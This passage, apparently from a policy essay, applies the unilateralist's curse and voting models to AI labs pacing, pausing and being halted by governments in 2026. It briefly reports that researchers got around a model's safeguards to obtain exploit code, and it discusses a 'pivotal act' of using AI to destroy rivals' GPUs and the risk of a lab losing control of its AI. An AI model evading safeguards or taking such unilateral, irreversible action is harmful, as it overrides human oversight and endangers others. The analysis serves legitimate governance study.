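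- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms cannot sustain joint pacing, because even slowing down together would cost each of them more in lost growth than it saved in risk.
- If λ is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both racing and pacing are stable. A firm is willing to pace itself if its rival does, but will race against a rival that always races.
- If λ is above (1 − g)α, pacing is stable and constant racing is not. A firm in the lead gains from slowing down for a while even if its rival never does.

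With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. If g, the rate of safety research, rises to 0.9, the cutoffs fall to 0.1 and 0.2. Faster safety research makes restraint easier to sustain because a firm that keeps pace with it gives up less growth.

In this model, a higher risk favours pacing, which is the opposite of Tan's conclusion. This is because a firm that races ahead puts its own future profits at risk, and its rival can respond to what it does. In Tan's model, each player decides only once, and the rival deploys if that player does not.

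Fudenberg and Koh also show that the value of slowing down alone depends on how the rival responds. In their example, the risk lies between the two cutoffs and one firm has a small lead. If the leader slows to the speed of safety research and its rival does the same after catching up, both stay safe permanently. If the rival keeps racing, the leader is safe only temporarily and loses its lead. Its expected payoff is then 0.3396 per unit of initial profit, about 1.5% less than the 0.3448 it would get by racing from the start, so it prefers to race.

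Fudenberg and Koh find that pacing is harder to sustain when firms can keep new models hidden for a fixed time before deploying them, because a firm can build a bigger lead before its rival notices and can respond. With the values above, a discount rate of 3 and a constant risk of 0.9, firms can sustain pacing if the delay is at most 0.61 units of time. With a risk of 0.6, the limit is only 0.09. If the risk is high enough, they can sustain pacing with any delay.

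Labs use their best models internally for weeks or months before the public hears of them, so this limit may matter in practice. A lab that pauses training also has trouble proving it to rivals, who may keep racing because they do not believe it.

The model has only two firms, and both know exactly how far safety research has progressed. Real labs have to estimate this. If each sets its pace by its own estimate, the most optimistic lab will be the first to get ahead of safety research, and its rivals may take this for the start of a race.

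### Anthropic's dropped pledge

Anthropic once promised to hold back regardless of what its rivals did. Its earlier Responsible Scaling Policy defined capability levels and the safeguards each would require, and included a commitment to pause, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's analysis for the research organisation GovAI. Firstpost reports that the company had to pause or delay training if a model's abilities outgrew its safety controls.

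Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, ended that unconditional promise. Anthropic describes its reason as a collective action problem. If one developer paused to put safeguards in place while others continued without them, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for.

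The first part of this argument is Hirshleifer's weakest-link rule applied to AI. The second part resembles the saviour premium, because it gives a lab that considers itself unusually responsible a reason to stay at the frontier. In the same document, Anthropic says it broadly expects to lead the industry in practices that reduce AI risks. That expectation may be right, but a less careful lab could believe the same about itself.

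The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. For example, it recommends that developers of models that could greatly accelerate AI research make a strong argument that even malicious employees could not use the models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic will not commit to following all these recommendations alone, but it makes some commitments that apply when it can be confident that other relevant developers are following them too. Like OpenAI's clause on marginal risk, this makes one company's precautions depend partly on its rivals'. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, still has an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

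Conditional commitments make sense in the coordination game that Abraham and colleagues describe, where each player wants to hold back if the other does. They protect a lab from being the only one to slow down and give rivals a reason to join in. But if every lab's restraint depends on the others', they can all wait for someone else to start. A lab must also be able to tell what its rivals are doing and judge for itself whether it is confident enough in their restraint.

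Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense when competitors were "blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Any lab could give the same reason for carrying on. If they all do, each correctly predicts that the others will carry on, and none learns whether a rival would have followed if it had held back.

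Critics were more concerned about trust. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post defending the change in a personal capacity, points out that Anthropic could always revise its policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. The post accepts that Anthropic was responsible for giving the impression of a firmer commitment. One commenter replied that employees had told them more than a dozen times that the policy did bind the company. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the blog thezvi, reports that some outsiders now consider all labs' safety commitments worthless.

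If that view spreads, the harm could extend beyond Anthropic. A pledge influences rivals only if they believe it, and the next lab to promise a pause will find it harder to convince them. In the extended version of Tan's model, q rises for everyone.

### From pausing to pacing

In August 2026, the month after the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI paused its frontier reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour, the Free Press Journal reported. This is some evidence against Tan's prediction that a "warning shot", a disaster serious enough to alarm people but not to end civilisation, would fail to slow the race. But the pause covered one company and one kind of work, and OpenAI still announced Astra's hacking abilities on 1 September.

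That month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to pace the frontier, which Fudenberg and Koh summarise as slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions can catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon expressed support. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which urged the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed for pacing.

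Pacing is a milder restriction than a pause. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, thezvi argues that most signatories want AI to progress at least as fast as the letter's opponents do, but want to avoid a far more extreme acceleration. A lab gives up less by slowing down in this way than by stopping completely, so it may be less tempted to defect. But a slowdown may also be harder to verify, since outsiders can more easily tell whether a lab has stopped than whether it is working a little too fast.

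Amodei's call for several labs to slow down together is compatible with Anthropic's earlier decision to drop its pledge, because the company had concluded that a single lab's restraint would achieve too little. Public support from rival chief executives may make each lab more confident that the others would join in. But a lab can voice support without committing to slow down, and one that intended to keep racing would also benefit from persuading its rivals to slow down.

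Fudenberg and Koh note that critics raise a different objection, that government intervention could mainly protect the leading companies and their profits. An agreement among those companies could have the same effect, since slower progress at the frontier gives newcomers time to catch up only if the rules allow them to.

Restraint by a few leading labs may also slow labs that do not hold back. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that limits on American companies alone would also slow China, partly because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to draw on. Similarly, a single lab that holds back a model could slow rivals that train their models on its answers or copy its methods. The formal models discussed above leave this effect out, because each player's progress in them depends only on its own effort. The length of the delay would depend on how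 much the other labs rely on the leader, and a close competitor with its own research would lose little time.

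## When one government or developer can stop AI for everyone

A lab that pauses leaves its rivals free to carry on. A halt binds everyone only if whoever orders it can stop the others too, which requires at least one of these powers:

- legal authority over all the labs that could supply the capability
- control of something they all need, such as advanced chips
- the ability to disable their projects by force

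The veto case applies only when one actor can stop AI for everyone, so that the most pessimistic actor decides for the whole group. A government that can halt AI only at home is in much the same position as a lab that pauses alone.

The power can also be temporary. If every lab with a certain capability is American, the US government can keep that capability from the public only until a foreign lab catches up.

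### Italy's block on ChatGPT

At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. It objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data on a large scale to train its models and did not check users' ages. OpenAI cut off access to ChatGPT from Italy, then restored it on 28 April after adding privacy information, a way for people to object to the use of their data, and an age check.

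The authority's order applied only in Italy. OpenAI kept training and selling its models elsewhere, and other European regulators set up a joint task force but imposed no blocks of their own.

Even inside Italy the effect was limited. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) compared the output of more than 8,000 professional programmers in Italy and other European countries. The Italians' output fell by about half in the first two business days and then recovered. Italians also made more use of tools for bypassing online censorship, so some of the recovery may have come from people who still had access to ChatGPT.

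### The order against Anthropic

The US government has much greater reach, because Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta are all American. On 12 June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5, which the company had released to the public three days earlier, and Claude Mythos 5, its version for trusted organisations.

The order covered foreigners inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company could not reliably check users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

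Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report from Amazon, whose researchers had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The government and Anthropic disagree about how serious this was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), a legal analysis, takes the government's case from David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, who said that the method could help to make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that much weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities.

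The government did not publish its legal basis. Rozenshtein thinks it probably relied on export regulations that let the Commerce Department impose a licence requirement immediately by sending the company a letter. The department had already used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Under the same regulations, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country, which would explain why the order covered Anthropic's staff.

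Export controls suit a model's weights better than they suit access to a running model. Someone could export the weights, but Fable 5's users never received them. The controls have not traditionally applied to foreigners who use American software remotely, and in January the House of Representatives passed a bill that would extend them to such use. Rozenshtein describes the order as the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

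On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations, around 100 companies and government agencies according to Evans (2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after it disappeared. According to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, officials lifted the controls once Anthropic had made several promises about security, including giving government testers earlier access to some new models. Anthropic also trained a new filter, which it says blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks more coding requests that are harmless.

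For these two models, the order worked as a veto. Anthropic says researchers at the Commerce Department's own testing centre, CAISI, considered both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If so, the more worried officials overrode the less worried ones, although the researchers may have reached that view only after the order.

The order was much less effective at blocking the capability. If Anthropic's tests were right, anyone could have found the same vulnerabilities with models that stayed on sale throughout.

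It is also unclear whether the government was making an honest judgment about safety. The Pentagon had already blacklisted Anthropic in a separate dispute, and Rozenshtein notes that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order. The remedies for the unilateralist's curse address honest misjudgments of the common good, so they would not help against an authority that blocks a company to punish it.

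### The request to OpenAI

Two weeks after the order, OpenAI limited the release of its new model, GPT-5.6, at the government's request. Tom's Hardware, citing The Information, reported that the request came from the White House offices responsible for cybersecurity and for science and technology. Unnamed sources also said that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had warned OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, not to release the model publicly without approval.

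The government approved each of the about 20 companies that got access to GPT-5.6 on 26 June, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI had expected that it might have to stagger the release, but not that officials would vet individual customers. In its announcement, OpenAI said this kind of process should not become the long-term default, but it complied because it saw doing so as the best route to a broad release within weeks.

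CAISI tested the model further, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. OpenAI then released the model publicly on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

The White House denied that it had stopped anything. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had given OpenAI a green light, but it also quoted an official as saying, "No such permission is required or granted." The official pointed to an executive order of 2 June that rules out mandatory licensing. The order set up a framework for companies to voluntarily give the government access to powerful models up to 30 days before a broader release (Fortune, 2026).

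OpenAI, too, called its cooperation voluntary, but it had just seen the government force a rival's models off the market. When a government has recently used its power, its requests can be almost as effective as orders.

Both interventions concerned access to finished models. Neither required a lab to stop training new ones, and neither applied to labs in other countries.

### Objections from Ball and the Stimson Center

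Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, published *What Should Be Done* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026) on the day of OpenAI's preview. He argues that the officially voluntary programme had in effect become a licensing system, and that nobody knew how to get a licence. He thinks even the administration did not know which safeguards it would accept as sufficient for a model as capable as Mythos.

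An unclear standard also makes a halt less informative. Unless other labs know which test a model failed, they cannot tell whether the halt reflects politics, excessive caution or evidence of danger.

Ball's other concern is money. In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, he says that labs recover a significant part of a frontier model's cost in the few months before competitors catch up, so each week of delay shortens that period. Companies are also building data centres on the assumption that they can sell AI services to the whole world. Ball had an interest in the matter because he had taken a job at OpenAI the week before (Page, 2026, *Two Drinks with. . . The Trump Adviser Headed to OpenAI*). He says the essay gives his own views, not the company's.

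The Stimson Center, a foreign policy think tank, is more worried about concentrated power. *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (Stimson Center, 2026) warns that a government could use safety restrictions to punish companies that displease it. Other countries have also learned that the United States can cut off their access to American models, which may lead them to choose Chinese ones.

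The Stimson Center expects restrictions to gain little time. It cites an estimate by the researcher Nathan Lambert that open models are six to nine months behind the best closed ones. By that estimate, an open equivalent of Mythos Preview, which was announced in April, would arrive between October 2026 and January 2027. The center would rather put money and attention into fixing vulnerable software, and notes that the administration had proposed cutting the budget of the government's cybersecurity agency.

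Six months could still be very useful if defenders used them to fix the worst flaws. The Stimson Center accepts that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos because it was the first model of its kind.

Many critics of the June interventions do not oppose government vetoes in principle. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* accepts that truly dangerous models probably need government oversight, but calls the order against Anthropic arbitrary because it followed no formal test or agreed threshold. Anthropic itself wants a law that lets the government block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process.

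### Chips and the machines that make them

A government with no authority over foreign labs may still control something they need. Nvidia designs most of the world's advanced AI chips, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all of them. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the chips' finest patterns. If TSMC or ASML stopped supplying a customer, that customer could not quickly find a replacement.

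Since October 2022 the United States has used this position to restrict China's access to advanced chips and chip-making equipment, including some foreign products that depend on American technology. The Dutch government has kept ASML from shipping its extreme ultraviolet machines to China since 2019.

The American rules change often. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which extended the controls to many more countries and to the weights of some models. According to CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework*, a model trained on controlled chips came under the rule unless its developer published the weights. Developers could therefore avoid the controls by publishing, which nobody can undo. President Trump rescinded the rule. In January 2026 the Commerce Department relaxed its policy on the H200, a powerful but older Nvidia chip, and began to consider sales to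 China case by case instead of presuming that it would refuse them.

Controlling chips is a slow way to stop AI. A lab that can't buy more chips can keep using the ones it has, and Chinese developers have continued to release strong models despite the restrictions.

The controls also aren't a veto on AI as a whole, because they leave American labs free to continue. They may lengthen the American lead, and so extend how long a later American halt would bind everyone. A true veto would require a supplier country to decide that nobody should have more advanced chips. The United States, the Netherlands and Taiwan could each cut production severely by refusing to cooperate, so the most pessimistic of the three would decide.

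### Deterrence by sabotage

A state could also attack a rival's AI project. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argue that great powers already face this threat from each other. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, after mutual assured destruction in nuclear strategy.

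A state that tries to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, before everyone else might lose control of the system, which could be catastrophic for everyone, or keep control and be able to dominate every other state. Its rivals lose either way, so they have reason to sabotage the project before it succeeds, by anything from covert interference to open attack. A state that expects sabotage has less reason to start such a project.

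To make this deterrence more stable, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that states agree on how a confrontation would escalate, build data centres away from cities, and let rivals see enough of their projects to prevent misunderstandings.

If the threat is credible, each state that can carry out such an attack has a veto. Suppose three states judge a project whose true value is +1, with independent errors of typical size 1. If each state attacked whenever it thought the project harmful, the chance of at least one attack would be 40.4%.

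But attackers risk retaliation, which should make them more careful. If each state attacked only when it valued the project below −1, the chance of a mistaken attack would fall to 6.7%. The same caution would also let harmful projects continue more often. For a project worth −1, the chance that at least one state stops it would fall from 99.6% to 87.5%.

Timing is a harder problem, because a state that relies on sabotage has to act before its rival's system exists, using an uncertain estimate of how close the system is to completion. A nuclear power, by contrast, can still retaliate after an enemy has struck. Outsiders can easily see data centres but not breakthroughs in software. A state may therefore start a war over a project that posed no danger if it acts on suspicion, or act too late if it waits for certainty.

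### The pivotal act

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a halt imposed by a developer rather than a state. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he argues that while only one or a few actors have artificial general intelligence, somebody must use it for a "pivotal act" that prevents anyone else from building a version that destroys the world. His example is using an AI system to destroy all the world's GPUs, the chips that labs use to train AI. He offers this to illustrate the kind of act he means, not as the actual plan.

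His argument depends on the number of actors. He thinks an agreement not to build the technology would fail because the chips are everywhere and knowledge of the methods keeps spreading. He expects that within two years of the first actor becoming able to destroy the world, five more will be able to do so. If any one of them could cause the catastrophe, the leader's restraint would only postpone it. The leader would have to remove the others' ability to build such a system before they caught up.

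The researcher Andrew Critch had objected to such plans two months earlier, in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022). He argues that the plans do harm long before anybody carries them out, because a lab that intends to shut down everyone else's projects gives the others reason to fear it and race against it, and makes it harder for labs to cooperate on safety.

Critch also argues that even if the world needs some way to prevent dangerous AI, it doesn't follow that one developer has to impose it by force. A lab with a very powerful system could instead show outsiders what the system can do, and governments that saw the danger could then regulate the hardware themselves.

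One objection is that governments may be too slow. Yudkowsky estimates they would have about two years, and several would have to act together. In June 2026, the US government restricted a model within days of its release, which suggests that an alarmed government can move quickly. But it acted on disputed evidence and against a single company, and the restriction had no effect on foreign labs.

Another reply is that a pivotal act need not be hostile. Yudkowsky had earlier defined the term on his website Arbital as an action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later, which could include something governments had agreed to. In *Pivotal Outcomes and Pivotal Processes* (2022), Critch says he would rather people aim for a process involving many institutions. In a 2023 article for *Time*, Yudkowsky called for governments to agree to shut down large training runs and to use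 military force against data centres that break the agreement.

If several labs could each attempt a forcible pivotal act, the unilateralist's curse would be severe, because either of two errors could lead a lab to try. It might overestimate the danger from its rivals or its control over its own AI. The first lab to act would tend to be one that had made an unusually large error of either kind.

### Comparing the two mistakes

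A government can usually lift a mistaken halt, as it did with Fable 5, but nobody can take back a dangerous model's weights once they are published. This difference is a reason to halt even when the danger is fairly unlikely, and a simple calculation shows how unlikely it can be.

Suppose a model is dangerous with probability p. Releasing a dangerous model does 300 units of harm, while each week without a harmless one costs 1 unit. An authority halts the release for T weeks, learns the truth, and then permits the release only if the model is harmless. If the halt prevents a share s of the harm that a dangerous model would do, it is worthwhile on average when

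p × s × 300 > (1 − p) × T.

The table shows how likely the danger must be for the halt to break even.

| Length of the halt | It prevents all the harm | It prevents a tenth of the harm |
|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks | 1.0% | 9.1% |
| 100 weeks | 25.0% | 76.9% |

In the most favourable case, an authority that halted every model with a 1% chance of being harmful would be wrong 99 times out of 100 and still do slightly more good than harm. An authority that has often halted harmless models is therefore not necessarily halting too readily. Some of the veto case's bias towards blocking may also be worth accepting if halts are short and effective.

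### When a halt is the worse mistake

The order against Anthropic may have prevented very little harm. If other models could already do what worried the government, s was close to zero, and even a three-week halt would have been hard to justify.

Halts can also last much longer than three weeks. An official who permits a harmful release can expect blame, while few people notice the benefits of a model that never appeared. Both sides wanted a quick end to the dispute over Fable 5, partly because, as Rozenshtein notes, a long ban could have shaken confidence in the American AI industry. A ban on a small company might not have created the same pressure to settle. By the time the order against Anthropic ended, the government had extended similar restrictions to OpenAI.

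Some harm from a halt is permanent even if the halt is brief. Organisations were using Mythos 5 to defend their software, and they lost it for at least two weeks. If attackers had broken in through a flaw the model would have found, lifting the order would not have repaired the damage. The commercial loss can be permanent too. If a lab has three months to earn back a model's cost before competitors catch up, a 19-day halt uses up about a fifth of that time.

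Deployments are also not always permanent. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 within hours of receiving the order. If a lab can monitor a model on its own servers and switch it off as soon as problems appear, a mistaken release might do 30 units of harm instead of 300. Even a three-week halt that prevented all of that harm would then be justified only if the danger were at least 9.1% likely.

A halt by force is no easier to reverse than a mistaken deployment. Unlike an order, which a government can withdraw, an attack on a data centre cannot be undone, and neither can the war that might follow. A lab that lost control of its AI during a pivotal act might never regain it.

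## Deferring to the group's judgment

Careful actors can weaken the unilateralist's curse without communicating, but they leave most of their combined knowledge unused. They can do better if they can talk or at least follow a common rule.

### What the principle of conformity asks

The principle applies to anyone in a unilateralist situation who acts out of concern for the common good. Bostrom and colleagues tell such an actor to "reduce your likelihood of unilaterally undertaking or spoiling the initiative" to a level that, judged in advance, "would be expected to lift the curse". A policy lifts the curse if, when everyone follows it, the curse is no longer expected to cause too many or too few initiatives.

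This principle still allows actors to act alone, but less often. It also covers blocking, so a government that can halt AI for everyone should be slower to do so, just as a lab should be slower to release a model. Even if the curse is lifted and the group has no bias in either direction, it will still make mistakes.

Actors can comply by pooling their evidence before they form a view, or by correcting their own estimates without discussion. They can also keep their own view and let the group, or one member of it, decide what happens. Bostrom and colleagues summarize this last approach as "comply in action, defy in thought". For example, a lab's leaders could keep believing that releasing a model would be good, and keep arguing for it, but hold the model back because the group had decided against release.

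People with different moral theories could accept deferring to the group. A rule consequentialist, who judges acts by the rules whose general acceptance would have the best consequences, could treat deference as a moral duty. Others could treat it as a practical way to take good steps and avoid bad ones. In the 2013 version of their paper, Bostrom and colleagues compare it to the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's justification of authority. Raz holds that people should accept an authority if following its directives helps them act on the reasons they already have better than following their own judgment would.

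### Sharing evidence

The most direct remedy is for the actors to share what they know. In the basic model, where errors are independent and have the same typical size, the group's best joint estimate is the average of the individual estimates. If the typical error of one estimate is 1, the typical error of an average of five is 1/√5, or about 0.45. For a harmful step worth −1, the average is above zero only 1.3% of the time, whereas at least one of the five estimates is above zero 57.8% of the time.

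Sharing information takes time, and the actors may not know who the others are. Sometimes the decision in dispute is whether to share the information at all. Bostrom and colleagues imagine scientists who have accidentally made an airborne form of HIV and must decide whether to publish. They can hardly ask every other expert without giving the secret away. An AI lab has a milder version of this problem if explaining how its model gained a dangerous skill would help rivals reproduce it.

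Even full disclosure may not produce agreement, because people start from different beliefs. The economist Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that ideally rational people cannot disagree if they started from the same beliefs and their current estimates are common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on. Two labs that started from different beliefs could exchange every test result and still disagree about a release, for example because only one of them expects advanced AI to be safe by default. They would then need a way to decide despite the disagreement.

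### Obeying existing institutions

The simplest way to defer to the group is to obey an existing institution. Bostrom and colleagues suggest deferring to laws or customs whenever the curse would lift if everyone did so. People already accept many such rules, so nobody has to design a new procedure or persuade others to adopt it.

The rules can be voluntary agreements. In the early 2000s, one research team published a way to make mousepox overcome genetic resistance in mice, and another built poliovirus without a natural template. Some people feared that these studies would help makers of biological weapons. A group of scientific journals then agreed to screen papers for findings that are easy to misuse and to seek outside advice before publishing them. The agreement had no legal force, and an author could presumably still have tried a journal that had not joined.

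This kind of deference fails where no institution covers all the actors. Bostrom and colleagues point out that if everyone defers to national law on an international matter, this creates a new unilateralist situation between nations, and the nation with the most favorable view of the action is the most likely to allow it.

Suppose twenty labs are spread across five countries, and every lab obeys its own government. If the governments' estimates are as error-prone as the labs' and equally independent, the risk that someone takes a harmful step worth −1 falls from 96.8% to 57.8%. National law has reduced the number of actors from twenty to five, but the most optimistic government still decides for the other four.

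An existing institution can also be biased, and deferring to it then spreads its bias to everyone. If the government that others obey wants its own companies to win a race, obeying it will not correct its judgment.

### The pause on recombinant DNA

Where no suitable institution exists, the actors can create one. American biologists did this in 1974, after they had learned to join DNA from different organisms. Some of them feared that the experiments might produce dangerous microbes, but any laboratory with the technique could have gone ahead.

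In April the biochemist Paul Berg met a small group of scientists at MIT, and they agreed to ask all researchers to stop certain experiments temporarily. According to Time's *DOOMSDAY*, the pause covered the types they thought most dangerous, which were those with animal tumour viruses and those that could make bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs. In an open letter published in *Science* on 26 July, they asked for the pause to last until an international conference could assess the hazards. Many scientists protested, but according to the US National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, everyone observed the moratorium.

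The conference met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. It produced broad agreement on guidelines under which the research could resume.

This is good evidence that researchers can defer to a group without a law compelling them, even when many of them disagree. But the request was unusually easy to accept. It covered only a few kinds of experiment, and the scientists were promised a meeting that might end the moratorium, which took place about seven months later. They did have something to lose, since they were competing for discoveries and Stanford University applied for a patent on the basic techniques during the moratorium, but an AI lab that holds back its main product for seven months gives up much more.

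The episode shows that the group could stop its most optimistic member from deciding alone for long enough to discuss the decision. It cannot show that the pause prevented any harm, because nobody knows what the postponed experiments would have done.

### Holding a majority vote

The biologists settled their guidelines by consensus. Bostrom and colleagues also suggest a majority vote among those able to take the step. Each actor should promote such a vote, abide by the result and encourage the others to do the same.

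Condorcet's jury theorem explains why this works. Suppose a step is equally likely to be good or bad, and each voter independently judges it correctly 75% of the time. A majority of three is wrong only if at least two voters are wrong together. The chance of this is

3 × 0.25² × 0.75 + 0.25³ = 15.6%,

compared with 25% for one voter alone. With five voters the majority is wrong 10.4% of the time, and with 15 only 1.7% of the time. Fifteen careful actors with equally good signals, but no way to communicate, were wrong 30% of the time.

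The theorem also works in reverse. If each voter is right only 40% of the time, a majority of 15 is wrong 78.7% of the time, compared with 60% for a single voter. A vote on a subject that nearly everyone misunderstands can therefore be worse than asking one person. Not every voter has to be better than a coin toss, though. Bostrom and colleagues cite work showing that it is enough for the voters' average accuracy to exceed 50%.

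The next table uses the basic model again, with five actors whose errors are independent. It shows how the two kinds of mistake change with the quota, for a harmful step worth −1 and a good step worth +1.

| Approvals needed out of five | Harmful step goes ahead | Good step missed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57.8% | 0.01% |
| 2 | 18.1% | 0.3% |
| 3 (majority) | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| 4 | 0.3% | 18.1% |
| 5 (unanimity) | 0.01% | 57.8% |

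Raising the quota from one to two cuts the risk from the harmful step by more than two-thirds, and the group still almost never misses the good one. With a majority rule, both mistakes are equally rare. If the two kinds of step are equally common, the group gains an average of 0.47 per proposal, close to the 0.5 it would get by always being right. Five careful actors who cannot communicate gain 0.43, and five naive actors gain 0.21.

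A majority vote does so well because it follows the middle estimate. Even an absurdly high estimate counts as only one vote.

Shared errors take away much of this advantage. If the correlation between any two actors' errors is 0.5, the chance that a majority of the five approves the harmful step rises from 3.1% to 10.6%. This is still far below the 41.4% chance of harm when any one of them can act alone. If their errors are identical, voting does not reduce the risk.

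### How many votes a dangerous step should need

A simple majority is the right quota when wrongly going ahead and wrongly holding back are equally bad. Publishing a dangerous model's weights could be much worse than delaying a harmless model, so a group might want more than a simple majority before it goes ahead. In Condorcet's setting, a formula gives the size of the majority needed.

Suppose a step is equally likely to be good or bad before anyone has studied it. Let L be the loss from taking a bad step and M the loss from missing a good one. Each of n voters is independently right with probability p, and k of them approve.

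Each approval multiplies the odds that the step is good by p / (1 − p), and each refusal divides them by the same amount. After k approvals and n − k refusals, the odds are

(p / (1 − p))^(2k − n).

Going ahead is worthwhile if these odds are at least L / M. Taking logarithms and solving for k gives the quota:

k ≥ n/2 + ln(L/M) / (2 ln(p / (1 − p))).

Suppose there are five voters, each right 70% of the time. If taking a bad step is as bad as missing a good one, the formula gives 2.5, so three votes are enough. If it is ten times as bad, the formula gives 3.9, so the group needs four votes. If it is fifty times as bad, the formula gives 4.8, so all five voters must agree.

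If the possible harm is a hundred times the possible benefit, approval requires 5.2 votes, which is more than the group of five has. Even a unanimous vote makes the odds only 69 to 1 that the step is good, and they need to be 100 to 1, so the group should decline. It could go ahead if it had better evidence or more voters. If each voter were right 80% of the time, five approvals out of five would be enough. With the original 70% accuracy, a group of fifteen would need eleven approvals.

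The formula also shows when one approval should be enough to act, which is the rule behind the unilateralist's curse. For these five voters, missing a good step must be at least 12.7 times as bad as taking a bad one. That might be true of a warning about an imminent disaster, where a false alarm does little harm.

Two of the assumptions matter a great deal. If only one proposal in ten is good, the odds start at 1 to 9, which has the same effect on the quota as making the bad step nine times worse. The 69 to 1 figure also depends on the voters making independent errors. If all five relied on the same flawed test, their unanimous approval would count for no more than one vote, or odds of 7 to 3, and requiring unanimity would protect the group no better than asking one of them.

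Economists have studied the same trade-off inside organisations. In *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986), Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz compared a "polyarchy", where any one of several decision-makers can approve a project, with a "hierarchy", where all of them must approve it. A polyarchy accepts more good projects and more bad ones than a hierarchy does. Which does better depends on the mix of projects and on how harmful each kind of mistake is. Labs that can each release a model form a polyarchy. When several states can each sabotage a project, they act as a hierarchy, because the project survives only if all of them leave it alone.

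### Weitzman's vote on cooling the planet

The voters discussed so far all want the same thing and differ only in their evidence. In *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities*, Weitzman (2015) derives a voting quota for voters who want different things. He studies free-driving in geoengineering, where the country that wants the most cooling sets the level for all.

In his model, each unit of cooling above a person's ideal costs that person λ, and each unit below it costs 1 − λ. The two costs are the same for everybody. Suppose a fraction f of the world's people want more cooling than there is now. A small increase saves each of them 1 − λ per unit and costs each of the others λ. It reduces the total loss if

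f × (1 − λ) > (1 − f) × λ,

which simplifies to f > λ. The best quota for an increase is therefore λ itself. Weitzman suggests, somewhat arbitrarily, that too much cooling is three times as bad as too little. That makes λ equal to 3/4, so an increase needs three-quarters of the votes. A reduction needs only one-quarter.

In Abatayo and colleagues' laboratory experiment, two teams wanted a total of 2, two wanted 6 and two wanted 10. Four of the six teams would vote to raise the total from 2 to 6, which is enough under majority rule. Weitzman's rule requires three-quarters, so the total would stay at 2.

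With 100 voters who are each right 70% of the time, and a bad step three times as bad as a missed good one, the evidence formula requires only 51 approvals, while Weitzman's rule requires 75. In Weitzman's model, each opponent is someone the step would harm, and adding more voters doesn't reduce that harm. Condorcet's model treats each opponent's vote only as evidence that the step is bad, which a small majority in favor outweighs. A vote on releasing an AI model would mix the two, since people would disagree both about the danger and about how much danger they are willing to accept for the benefits.

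Weitzman's low voting threshold for reversing a decision would also be less useful for AI than for cooling the planet. A quarter of the voters could order a company to withdraw a model that runs only on the company's servers, but no vote can recall weights that have been published.

Weitzman imagines a permanent assembly in which each country's votes depend on its population, with an executive that can penalise countries that disobey. He himself calls the proposal naive, because international votes have very rarely been binding.

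### Deciding without a meeting

When the actors cannot hold a vote, Bostrom and colleagues suggest that each imagine one and take the step only if they judge that a majority of those able to take it would be in favour. If everyone predicted the others' views perfectly, the result would match a real vote, and the risk in the basic example would be 3.1%.

An imagined vote has an advantage over a real one when the decision is whether to reveal a secret, because the actor can consider how people would vote if they knew the secret, without telling them.

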